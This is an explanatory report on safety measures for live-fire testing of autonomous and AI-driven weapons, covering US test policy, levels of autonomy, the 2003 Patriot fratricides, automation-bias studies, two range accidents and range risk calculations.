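# Safety measures for live-fire testing of AI-driven autonomous weapons and drones

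## How weapons are tested and what changes when AI controls them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This definition comes from the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025), and governments have not agreed on an international one. Such weapons do not need artificial intelligence in the modern sense. The Israeli Harpy, a decades-old drone, can circle over an area for up to nine hours and dive on any radar whose signal matches an entry in its onboard library. It needs only ordinary software to do this, as Gregory Allen explained in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022), a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. Newer designs rely on machine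 learning, in which software learns from many examples to recognise a tank or a radar.

Armed forces test a weapon before they put it into operational use. They test to find faults, so the people running a test have to assume that the weapon may do the wrong thing and protect everyone nearby. With an autonomous weapon, they also have to assume that it may attack the wrong target.

### From simulation to soldiers

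A loitering munition is a drone that searches or waits over an area and then destroys itself in an attack. One with a camera and software trained to find armoured vehicles might go through simulation, unarmed flight, flights with an inert and then a live warhead, and finally trials with soldiers. Real programmes overlap these steps and go back whenever a fault turns up. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) groups the same work into contractor testing, developmental testing, operational testing and a last phase after the military has accepted the system.

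The manufacturer's engineers are in charge of the simulation. They can run the drone's software through an artificial landscape thousands of times without putting anyone at risk. But if the simulated tanks are too clean or the simulated light too even, the engineers will arrive at the range with too much confidence in the software. Pentagon guidance now urges government testers to join at the simulation stage, because developers refine machine-learning models continually from the first day.

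On the range, developmental testing, which engineers do during design to find faults and check specifications, starts with unarmed flight. The drone's software picks out targets, but the team has disabled the attack and only compares the picks with what was on the ground. The dangers are the same as for any small aircraft: the drone can stray, fall on someone or injure the launch crew. A test director runs the flight, and a range safety officer, whose job is to protect people and property, can order it to end. Much of this work takes place at permanent military test organisations. The Air Force Test Center, for example, handles developmental testing of crewed and uncrewed aircraft and munitions, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023).

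*Safe and Effective* (2025), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommended that the Pentagon widen its test safety policies to suit AI-enabled and autonomous systems, since the risk to human life differs from that in crewed aircraft. The risk differs for the pilot, who is no longer aboard, but much less for the launch crew and anyone under the flight path. Without a pilot, the test also loses the person who would once have been first to notice that something was wrong. The Department of Defense says in its guidebook that when a system acts physically without human control, responsibility for safety moves from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester.

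Next, the team fits an inert warhead, which has the weight and shape of the real one but no explosive. The same director and safety officer are in charge, but the drone now completes an attack for the first time. The impact alone can kill, and the software may steer the drone into a camera truck instead of the old tank hull set out as its target. This is the last stage at which a mistake in target selection would damage a truck rather than cause an explosion.

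When a test uses a live warhead, explosives specialists take charge of the munition on the ground, and the range safety officer keeps people out of the danger zone, which is the ground, water and airspace that the weapon or its fragments could reach. This step adds most of the physical danger, because the warhead can go off during handling, throw fragments further than expected, or fail to explode and have to be dealt with afterwards. If the inert flights were thorough, testers learn comparatively little about the AI from this step, because the software should be the same as before.

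In operational testing, ordinary soldiers use the drone under realistic conditions before it is fully fielded. A military test organisation runs the trial. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation must approve the plan for major programmes and any others the director chooses to oversee. In programmes subject to the law on operational testing, the U.S. Code's *Chapter 307* does not allow an assessment based exclusively on computer modelling, simulation or programme documents to replace the trial. The soldiers know the drone less well than its engineers do and may misread its display. Making the trial more realistic also means having more people and vehicles about, which increases the risk that the drone hits something by mistake.

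### Two meanings of "live fire"

In ordinary use, a live-fire test is any test or exercise in which a weapon releases real munitions. This includes the flight with the live warhead and may include the soldiers' trial. The US legal term "live fire test and evaluation" is narrower, covering the tests that Congress requires under Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which governs the armed forces, before certain weapons can go beyond small early production batches. Lethality testing means firing the munition at suitable targets loaded with the fuel and explosives they would carry in combat. Survivability testing means firing likely enemy munitions at the system itself, with emphasis on casualties among its users.

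Neither test checks whether the weapon chooses its targets correctly. The imagined drone could pass a lethality test by destroying the tank testers aimed it at and still mistake a bus for a tank later. It might also be exempt from the legal requirement. The survivability rule applies to major systems with features that protect their users in combat, and a small drone has no user aboard. The lethality rule applies to missile programmes and to munitions programmes that are major systems or plan to buy more than a million rounds. The defence secretary can extend the survivability rule to other systems. He can also waive the tests if he certifies to Congress that they would be unreasonably expensive and impractical, and the president can suspend the rules in time of war or mobilisation. The Pentagon's manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, Department of Defense (2024), distinguishes this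 kind of testing from operational testing and has procedures for both.

### Levels of autonomy

The danger of a test depends a good deal on who chooses the target. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) distinguishes three levels of autonomy and determines which weapons need approval from top officials. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days. No new text appears to be public as of early October, so this report uses the 2023 definitions.

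A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It can still handle tasks such as tracking, ranking the selected targets, timing the shot and steering the final approach by itself. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system selects its own targets, but its operator can watch it and stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The widest category, the autonomous weapon system, includes every weapon that can select and engage targets by itself after activation, supervised or not.

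Public debate more often describes human control in terms of a decision loop. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack before it happens. With a human on the loop, the weapon may act by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves attacks or supervises the weapon once it is active. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), an article in an online law and policy journal, roughly equates "in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with operator-supervised ones.

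Semi-autonomous weapons only loosely match the idea of a person in the loop, in two ways that matter for safety. An operator who selects a target group makes one decision that may cover several attacks. A "fire and forget" missile also counts as semi-autonomous, even if nobody can call it back after launch, as long as the operator's methods make it likely that the missile will find only the selected target. A person in the loop may therefore have given permission without being able to stop the weapon afterwards.

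The same drone can operate at any of these levels. If the operator of the imagined munition marks one tank on a screen and the drone then steers itself to it, the use is semi-autonomous. If the operator instead lets it attack any armoured vehicle inside a square of the map, while watching the video and ready to abort, it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. If the radio is switched off, it is an autonomous weapon with nobody supervising. An enemy can also cause this last change by jamming the link, so testers need to find out what the drone does when it loses contact.

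Real products show the same range. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, yet its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final decision on each engagement. Just Security concludes that a potentially autonomous weapon is reportedly run as a semi-autonomous one. The evidence is thin, since it comes from the company's marketing and an interview with its head. But for any drone with more than one mode, a good record when a person approves every attack is little evidence of how the drone will perform without that approval, because the person may have been catching its errors unnoticed.

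The term "specific target group" can also be hard to apply. It covers a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. Just Security describes a case in which aircraft spot a tank formation, but the tanks have scattered by the time a drone swarm arrives 20 minutes later. It is unclear whether the swarm may hunt the tanks one by one. Without an answer, a tester cannot decide whether a drone that does so has passed or failed.

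US policy does not guarantee a human in the loop either. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and CSIS noted in 2022 that even senior officers wrongly believed it required more. Since then, policy has moved towards a human on the loop. A revision of US targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, describes a future shift to systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true only if the doctrine describes a future practice, which testers would have to prepare for well in advance.

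### Why learned behaviour is hard to test

Engineers write the rules of conventional software, and testers can read them. In machine learning, developers show a model many examples and correct it when its output is wrong, until it has formed its own procedure. That procedure is stored as a very large set of numbers, hundreds of millions of them in some computer-vision models. The numbers generally have no plain meaning, so testers cannot read through them to find the rule for identifying a tank. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats older, rule-based AI as "just software" for testing purposes and reserves its warnings for learned models. It states that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many of these models.

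Part of the reason is that there are too many combinations of conditions to test. If ten conditions affect what a camera sees, such as light, dust and the angle of approach, and each has only five possible values, there are 5<sup>10</sup>, or about 9.8 million, combinations. A range that flew ten tests every day would need more than 2,600 years to try each one once. Conventional weapons also face many combinations, but engineers can often infer how they will perform in untested conditions. If a bomb's fuze works at a shallow angle and at a steep one, it will probably work in between. A learned model can be sensitive to small changes in its input, so success in two conditions does not guarantee success in between. Simulation can cover far more combinations than flight tests can, but only those its builders thought to include.

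AI-driven weapons can also encounter conditions unlike anything in their training examples. The Department of Defense describes the result as "unknown performance in untested scenarios". A test range may be a poor place to discover it, because the ground is familiar and the targets are often the same few hulks. An enemy will use camouflage and decoys to make things look unfamiliar.

Updates complicate testing because retraining a model on new data produces a new model, and earlier test results may not apply to it. Keeping the old model is also risky, since its performance can fall as the battlefield changes. The 2023 directive requires testing to confirm that the autonomy software can be rapidly reprogrammed, but it also requires appropriate testing of any change made after initial operational testing, to ensure that critical safety features have not degraded. In his CSIS commentary, Allen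 proposed that senior officials approve the procedure for retraining and testing, and name the new features that would trigger another review, instead of reviewing every new model. This is sensible, but it depends on the tests being good enough to catch a bad update. The time available for testing is also under pressure. In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026), a US senator, asked how the Pentagon would manage the risks if its revised directive compressed testing.

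A weapon that kept learning after deployment would be even harder to test. Ayeza Areej, a researcher in Islamabad, argues in Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* (2026) that certification is no longer certain once such a weapon meets conditions that were absent from its tests. She acknowledges that most AI systems are static, meaning that they learn from a fixed set of data, and that the battlefield cases she cites did not involve weapons adapting in the field. For now, ordinary updates that people choose to install are the more pressing problem.

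### Four kinds of safeguard

Testing cannot cover every case, so the people responsible for live-fire tests also depend on safeguards that limit the harm when a weapon acts in unintended ways. It helps if these safeguards fail for different reasons. For example, jamming may cut an operator's link to the weapon, but it does not affect whether the range has cleared people from the area.

- **Limits in the design** are features of the weapon itself that restrict what it can do, such as a geofence, a boundary in software that the drone's programming forbids it to cross.
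- **Human control** means that a person approves each attack, or watches the weapon and can stop it.
- **Range limits** keep the weapon and its fragments inside a closed area and keep people out of it.
- **Approval procedures** require officials to examine the evidence and give permission before a test, or before the weapon moves on to development or fielding.

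## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the limits of human supervision

In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Patriot is a ground-based air-defence system that finds aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptor missiles at them. It followed rules programmed by its engineers, so machine learning did not cause the accidents. They are still relevant to AI-driven weapons because soldiers were supervising a weapon that could attack by itself, and their supervision did not prevent the deaths.

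Patriot has two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the attack, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in airspace that friendly aircraft also use, and is much more likely to misidentify what it detects. Hawley, a US Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and similar systems, argued that the Army never fully grasped the difference between the two environments.

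### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on the display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar signals, was coming straight at them. The crew fired and killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF inquiry, the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

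The crew could check the target using "identification friend or foe" (IFF), equipment on military aircraft that automatically answers a coded radio signal. The battery sent an encrypted signal, but the Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that did not show in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment. The computer treated the lack of a reply as evidence of an enemy missile. Its other criteria were broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado matched them as it started its descent.

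The crew could see little beyond the symbol and the failed IFF check. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system".

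It is less clear how much of the decision the crew made. The RAF board described the battery's operation as "autonomous", meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters. The board's summary describes the crew launching the missile but does not name the operating mode. Hawley implies that the mode was automatic, since he writes that commanders later arranged for batteries to "remain" in it. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside advisers to the US defence secretary, described Patriot's wartime operating protocol as "largely automatic".

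US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a Pentagon news story. Its investigators found no negligence. The crew could therefore follow the procedures and still shoot down a friendly aircraft.

### The Hornet

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted an additional check before each launch. They told batteries to leave the computer in automatic mode but keep the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone switched a launcher back to ready. This extra step contributed to the next accident ten days later.

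On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet back to his carrier from a mission near Karbala, in central Iraq. A Patriot battery reported an Iraqi missile to its command centre, where staff also classified the track as a missile. Seconds later, a battery nearer the front detected the same track, and its crew concluded that they were the target. The reports reinforced one another, according to the Central Command summary quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). The Post wrote that the command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles.

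Hawley gives a different account of that order. The tactical director, the officer in charge, said "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the battery was in automatic mode, so a ready launcher would fire at once. The director either did not know the mode or forgot it under pressure. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes a passage from the official summary in which the command centre orders the battery "to launch status", which fits this version.

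*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) reports that the crew had only seconds to act. Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter, had travelled with the battalion before the shootdown and relied on unnamed Army sources for the event. They told him that the display showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the battery's position. The crew could have called up the object's speed, which would have distinguished a jet from a missile, but the interceptors launched before anyone did. About 100 miles to the south, another battery had orders to fire at the second Hornet, which had also appeared as a missile. That battery's officers had more time and held fire to examine the flight data, and the aircraft survived.

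Investigators and experts also disagree about what the radar had detected. According to Central Command, the operators mistook a real aircraft for a missile. Hawley says that electromagnetic interference created a false track, and that the interceptor's own seeker then found White's aircraft nearby. If he is right, the crew would have had to question whether the object existed, not just whether it was friendly. The dispute may never be settled because, according to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders was working.

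An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### Warnings before the war

The Army had seen signs of these problems for decades. Studies that Hawley worked on before Patriot entered service in 1984 suggested that the automatic mode was too "brittle" to use against aircraft, meaning that it handled unusual or ambiguous situations badly. The Army at first told crews not to use it, but in the 1991 Gulf War they needed it to engage Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles. Despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army was confident in the system after the war and then reduced its crews' training and experience.

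Hawley warned of trouble in a 1992 paper, and he says one of the Army's investigators later told him it had predicted everything that went wrong in 2003. This is his own account, but the Defense Science Board separately found that the encrypted IFF had performed poorly in many training exercises, and its members were "puzzled" that nobody had pushed through a lasting fix. Hawley also says that some operational tests before the war had produced incidents like those of 2003.

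More warnings came just before the invasion. Riggs was in the battalion's operations centre in Kuwait when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in and shouted "Don't shoot!" Soldiers said they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. An officer was sending daily reports about false tracks to higher command. According to an internal Army review that Riggs cites, a battery in Jordan had already encountered false tracks, but nobody told some units in Kuwait. Crews could not practise on the false tracks because Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce them.

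Around the same time, the general in charge of the Army's air and missile defence told Riggs that he trusted the newest version of Patriot because it had passed numerous test shots. Like lethality tests, such shots are poor evidence of how often the system will mistake friendly aircraft for enemies in a crowded sky. The Defense Science Board counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged and some 41,000 coalition sorties during the 30 days of fighting. If the system had mistaken just one sortie in 1,000 for a missile, it would have produced about 41 false alarms and nine real ones, so more than four in five alarms would have been false.

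After White's death, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, barred batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The RAF's commander recommended that a control authority test every aircraft's IFF after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning respond to every kind of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board called for safe return corridors for aircraft, better sharing of radar data and more operator control over Patriot's main actions.

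The Army added oversight to its firing decisions and began teaching crews to question the computer's classifications. But it did not lengthen training substantially, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became fully proficient. In 2017, Hawley wrote that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests of software upgrades, especially when events departed from the script.

### What a human check needs

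A person at the controls is a safeguard only if they have time, training, the authority to refuse, and information that does not come from the machine. The Patriot crews of 2003 lacked most of these.

Near Karbala, two batteries and a command centre agreed that a missile was coming. Their agreement was weak confirmation because all three relied on Patriot equipment and could share the same mistake. An air controller who knew which aircraft were returning, or a different kind of radar, would have been a better check. The Defense Science Board found that the data links between Patriot, radar aircraft and warships were too weak to provide such a check reliably. An independent check should be easier to arrange on a test range, where staff can control the airspace and track everything in it with separate instruments.

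The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to act, and the nature of their job made that minute harder to use well. An Army general described the job to Hawley's organisation as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at watching for rare events, and when a machine does the routine work, they take longer to notice a fault and regain control. A safety pilot aboard an AI-flown test aircraft may face the same difficulty.

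Training can shorten that delay, but only if it covers the machine's failures. Before the war, the Army concentrated on drilling crews and certifying them for duty, and gave them little practice at spotting false alarms. In Hawley's view, an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. Better simulators would help, but they are least useful for the extreme situations in which an operator most needs to step in.

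Operators also need controls that let them refuse to fire, and permission to do so, because an operator who expects punishment for a wrong refusal will probably fire. The southern battery's officers held fire despite their orders. The day after White's death, officers in the battery that had shot him down saw 15 ballistic missiles on their display at once and lost contact with the command centre. They had the authority to fire, but they no longer trusted the system and did nothing, Riggs's sources said. They believed afterwards that the tracks were friendly aircraft. Holding fire was still dangerous, since the battalion had received warnings of chemical attack.

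Patriot's design made it harder for operators to refuse an attack, because its automatic mode gave them few points at which to influence one. US rules had long required "positive human control" over such systems, but nobody had clearly defined the term. In Hawley's experience, officials were satisfied if there was "a warm body" at the console.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. The opposite error, rejecting a machine's advice when it deserves trust, is called algorithm aversion. Psychologists have studied both for years, mostly outside the military.

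In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they saw ten more pictures with parts of the aircraft hidden, and had seven or ten seconds for each. An adviser then gave an opinion and they could change their answer, except in a control condition without advice. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had undergone extensive testing, and whether it was right.

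Participants switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20% among people with the least background in AI, 25% among those with somewhat more, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn concluded that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. That is plausible, but switching was not always a mistake, because the advice was sometimes right. Many participants also had good reason to take advice, since they averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely better than guessing.

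In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares their results in the easier rounds, where a careful participant could work out the answer, with those of 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Counting trials with right and wrong advice together, cadets gave up their own answer for wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, against 9% for the public. For trials with wrong advice alone, the researchers' statistical model estimates the rates at 8.3% and 18.2%. The difference persisted after they adjusted for the cadets' better practice scores.

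The researchers also reported that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would mean that the cadets' training had not eliminated algorithm aversion. This result looks doubtful because the analysis seems to include trials in which the cadet already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions had an AI adviser, so about 524 trials should have included AI advice. The analysis has 516, nearly all of them.

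Cadets were nearly twice as likely to switch when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, while the young civilians barely distinguished between tested and untested advisers. The cadets' response is sensible if the description is true, but it also means an exaggerated test record could mislead careful operators.

It is unclear how far these results apply to Patriot crews. Participants faced no danger or long hours of waiting, and they gave their own answer before seeing the advice, whereas the Patriot crews saw the computer's classification first. The experiments also did not test whether people overlook a threat when the machine raises no alarm. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate, so supervisors may need to be more alert when a weapon is more reliable.

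### When people are too slow or mistaken

Some attacks leave no time for a person to approve each shot. In 2003, Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. The Defense Science Board judged eight interceptions successful and the ninth probably so, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Despite his criticism, Hawley accepts that operators could not cope with a large salvo unless the computer did most of the work. US policy similarly exempts some supervised defensive weapons from the approval by top officials that other autonomous weapons need.

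The restrictions imposed after White's death also created a risk, because there was often too little time to get the Air Force's permission to fire before a ballistic missile landed. The rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, which Hawley attributed to luck.

People also misidentify targets on their own. In 1994, US F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq, killing 26 people, according to the congressional audit office (GAO, 1997). In March 2001, a Navy pilot at Kuwait's Udairi Range mistook an observation post for his target and dropped three bombs, killing six people (Rhem, 2001, *Pilot Error Caused Bombing Deaths at Kuwaiti Range*).

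Human operators sometimes overrule a system that is correct. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence operators, examines this shootdown and two other airliner losses alongside the Patriot cases.

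These accidents do not show that a machine would do better overall, which would require comparing error rates in similar conditions. Software errors also have the disadvantage that every battery running the same version may repeat them. Human and technical faults often occur together. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea after the ship's crew mistook the jet for an anti-ship missile, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*. The ship's identification systems had been breaking down an average of 11 times a day, according to one account of the investigation, Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*.

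Hawley proposes matching the level of automation to the situation. Automatic mode makes sense against a mass missile attack, but it was a poor choice in 2003, when there were thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile. Matching may become harder if future enemies attack with aircraft and missiles together, as the Defense Science Board expected, because a crew would have to let the computer fire quickly at some targets while checking others carefully.

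## Two range accidents and the rules that keep weapons inside a range

Test ranges rely on distance and physical barriers as well as supervision, because a weapon can malfunction faster than anyone can react. In 2007, an anti-aircraft gun at Lohatla, South Africa, turned towards the soldiers beside it and killed nine people. In 2013, a target drone flew into an American cruiser, USS Chancellorsville. Both accidents happened in training, and neither system relied on machine learning. Ranges use much the same barriers for AI-driven weapons.

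### The gun at Lohatla

On the morning of 12 October 2007, a South African air-defence battery lined up eight guns at the army's Combat Training Centre. Each was a twin-barrelled 35 mm Oerlikon with computerised controls and a crew of four. The guns stood 20 metres apart and faced north, towards ground targets 1.5 to 2 kilometres away. The soldiers had been training for a month, but this was their first day with live ammunition.

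The defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, described the accident to parliament in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (2007). The gun at the right-hand end jammed, and technicians repaired it while the other seven kept firing, which he called a normal drill. When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung all the way to the left until it pointed along the line of guns. One barrel fired a burst of 15 to 20 shells, which killed or injured members of all seven other crews, who numbered 28 in total. Nine soldiers died and 15 were injured.

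Accounts of the burst differ. Lekota wrote that it lasted less than a second, and the Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) reports one-eighth of a second. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reports eight shells in two seconds. A barrel of this type fires about nine rounds a second, so 15 to 20 shells would take roughly two seconds. The official account contradicts an early newspaper story, retold in the Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007), that described hundreds of shells and an officer struggling to stop the gun. If the burst lasted two seconds or less, the experienced safety officer on duty had no realistic chance to intervene.

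In January 2008, Lekota announced that a military board of inquiry had blamed a mechanical failure, as Neo Semono's *Lekota: Lohatla deaths were an accident* (2008) reports. A connection had broken between the gearbox that turns the gun sideways and the lever that selects hand or motor drive. Inspectors found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa about the failure or how to prevent it. Two days before the accident, another battery had fired 500 to 800 rounds from each of eight guns without any trouble that would have exposed the weakness.

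The gun also lacked an effective second barrier. In electric mode, it moved within boundaries the crew had set in its computer. But the battery was using manual mode, in which the crew aims the gun and then clamps it in position. The boundaries gave no protection in that mode, so only the clamp could keep the gun pointing north. Lekota did not explain why the clamp failed. The technicians may have released it during the repair, or the gun's drive may have overpowered it.

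Richard Young, an engineer whose company had worked on upgrades to South Africa's air-defence artillery in the 1990s, told Engelbrecht that the gun's end-stops seemed to be missing. End-stops are physical blocks that keep a gun from turning beyond a set arc, and Young said these would also have cut the gun's electrical and hydraulic power. They should have stopped the gun whether a software fault or a broken pin made it turn. But Young was relying on second-hand information, and the findings Lekota announced did not settle whether the stops were missing.

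Young had earlier suspected the software too. He told ITWeb, a South African technology news site, that he had seen a gun go out of control several times during trials in the mid-1990s. The testers had put up two steel poles with a rope between them to stop the gun swinging, and it eventually knocked the poles down. He had also heard that Oerlikon had warned against fully automatic control of these guns. South Africa was under an arms embargo, so it automated them without the company's help.

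The board and the police both ruled out a software fault and negligence. The sheared pins are good evidence of a mechanical weakness, but they do not explain what powered the swing or why nothing stopped it. Outsiders could not easily check the board's reasoning because the ministry was unlikely to release the whole report, Lekota's spokesman told the Mail & Guardian. The soldiers' union wanted independent ballistics experts to certify the guns, according to the Sowetan (2007). The army had already suspended firing of all its 35 mm anti-aircraft guns, and the board recommended a redesign and new operational tests before the army accepted them again.

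### The drone that hit USS Chancellorsville

On 16 November 2013, the cruiser Chancellorsville was practising off Point Mugu, California, against a BQM-74E, a jet-powered target drone about 13 feet long that was simulating a missile. Controllers on shore flew the drone straight at the ship and then ordered it to turn away, but it did not turn. It punched a three-foot hole in the ship and started a fire, and two of the roughly 300 people on board suffered minor burns. Repairs took about six months and cost $30 million, according to NBC 7 San Diego's *Human Error Contributed to Drone Crash Into Navy Ship*.

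The Navy completed its investigation in March 2014 and found that equipment faults were the main cause. USNI News (2014) published the report. The controllers were using the System for Naval Target Control, which sends radio commands from a ground station to a transponder on the drone. Navy Matters' *Chancellorsville Drone Strike Accident* (2019), a critical blog post that quotes the report at length, describes two problems with the system. An incorrect configuration flooded its network with messages and made it unstable. The system also used a crowded part of the radio spectrum, where interference could make drones hard to control. Either problem could have blocked the order to turn, and it is unclear how much each contributed.

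The control team, miles from the ship, had seen the system fail or behave oddly several times that day. They launched the drone anyway and did not warn the ship, so its crew had no reason to expect trouble.

The Chancellorsville's weapon system recommended firing at the drone, but the crew did not fire. They had learned in earlier exercises to doubt the ship's display, which sometimes kept showing a drone on its old course after it had turned away, so an approaching track could look normal. Experience with their display had also misled the Patriot crews in 2003, but into the opposite error of believing in missiles that were not there.

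Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, wrote that almost everyone involved had thought a collision extremely unlikely and had focused on collecting data. Their "false confidence in the system" made them slower to recognize the danger and act. The test conductor called "Rogue Drone" 17 seconds after the impact. At its top speed of 515 knots, the drone could cover about 4.5 kilometres in that time, so a useful warning had to come while the drone was still far from the ship.

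The exercise needed a safeguard that did not depend on the faulty control system. That system both flew the drone towards the ship and had to turn it away, and nothing independent of it ended the flight in time. The planned course added to the danger because the drone would hit the ship unless someone intervened. If the controllers had aimed it to pass at a safe distance, a missed turn would have been harmless. Such a course would have looked less like a real attack, and the Navy had to weigh the lost realism against the risk to the crew.

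Harris held both teams responsible. He took administrative action against the captain and three other officers or crew members, and he questioned whether the control team should keep serving the fleet's ships. The captain, Andrew Hesser, called the accident a reminder of the hazards of realistic training, according to KSL's *Navy: Human error partly to blame for drone crash*. Realistic training did add risk, but the controllers did not have to launch with a system that had been failing all day.

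### Danger zones and limits on aim

Range safety planning starts with the danger zone. Analysts calculate how far the weapon could travel and in which directions, then add room for aiming errors, wind, ricochets and fragments. Before firing, range staff close the area, warn pilots and mariners, and check that nobody has entered.

For a gun on a fixed mount, the danger zone is a wedge with the gun at its tip. It extends well beyond the target, because a shell that misses keeps going. Its width depends on how far the gun can turn. At Lohatla, the other crews were safe from the right-hand gun only while it faced north. After it swung left, they were 20 to 140 metres from its barrels.

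A range can enforce the sides of the slice in several ways. Software can stop the gun from turning past a set angle, a clamp can hold the gun still, and steel stops can block it if the drive fails. A firing cut-out lets the gun turn but breaks the firing circuit when the barrel points outside the permitted arc. It would still protect people if the clamp broke, provided it took the barrel's angle from its own sensor. If it relied on the aiming computer for that angle, one wrong number could defeat both the software limit and the cut-out.

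After a repair, a crew can unload the gun and move it through its arc before rejoining the firing line. Range staff can also position the guns so that none could hit a whole row of people, or put protective walls between the guns.

### How ranges calculate the risk

A range may be too small for a danger zone that contains every imaginable failure, so planners also estimate the remaining risk to people outside the cleared area. The Range Commanders Council, which represents US military test ranges, publishes common limits for this risk in its Standard 321.

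The usual measure is expected casualties, the average number of people whom a flight would kill or seriously injure if the range could repeat it many times. A simple version of the formula is:

Expected casualties = probability of failure × lethal area × population density

The lethal area is the ground on which the crash would cause a casualty. Suppose a drone has a 0.01 probability of crashing outside the cleared area, a lethal area of 50 square metres, and 10 people per square kilometre living beneath it. Fifty square metres is 0.00005 square kilometres, so the expected casualties per flight are 0.01 × 0.00005 × 10 = 0.000005, or 5 in a million. On average, there would be one casualty in 200,000 such flights.

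Standard 321 limits expected casualties among the general public to 100 in a million per mission, 20 times the figure in the example. It also caps the risk to any one member of the public at 1 in a million. If the drone were equally likely to crash anywhere in an area of 100 square kilometres, a person living there would face a risk of 5 in a billion. The limits for people essential to the mission are higher, at 300 in a million for the group and 10 in a million for each person. The council revises the standard, so planners need to check the current edition.

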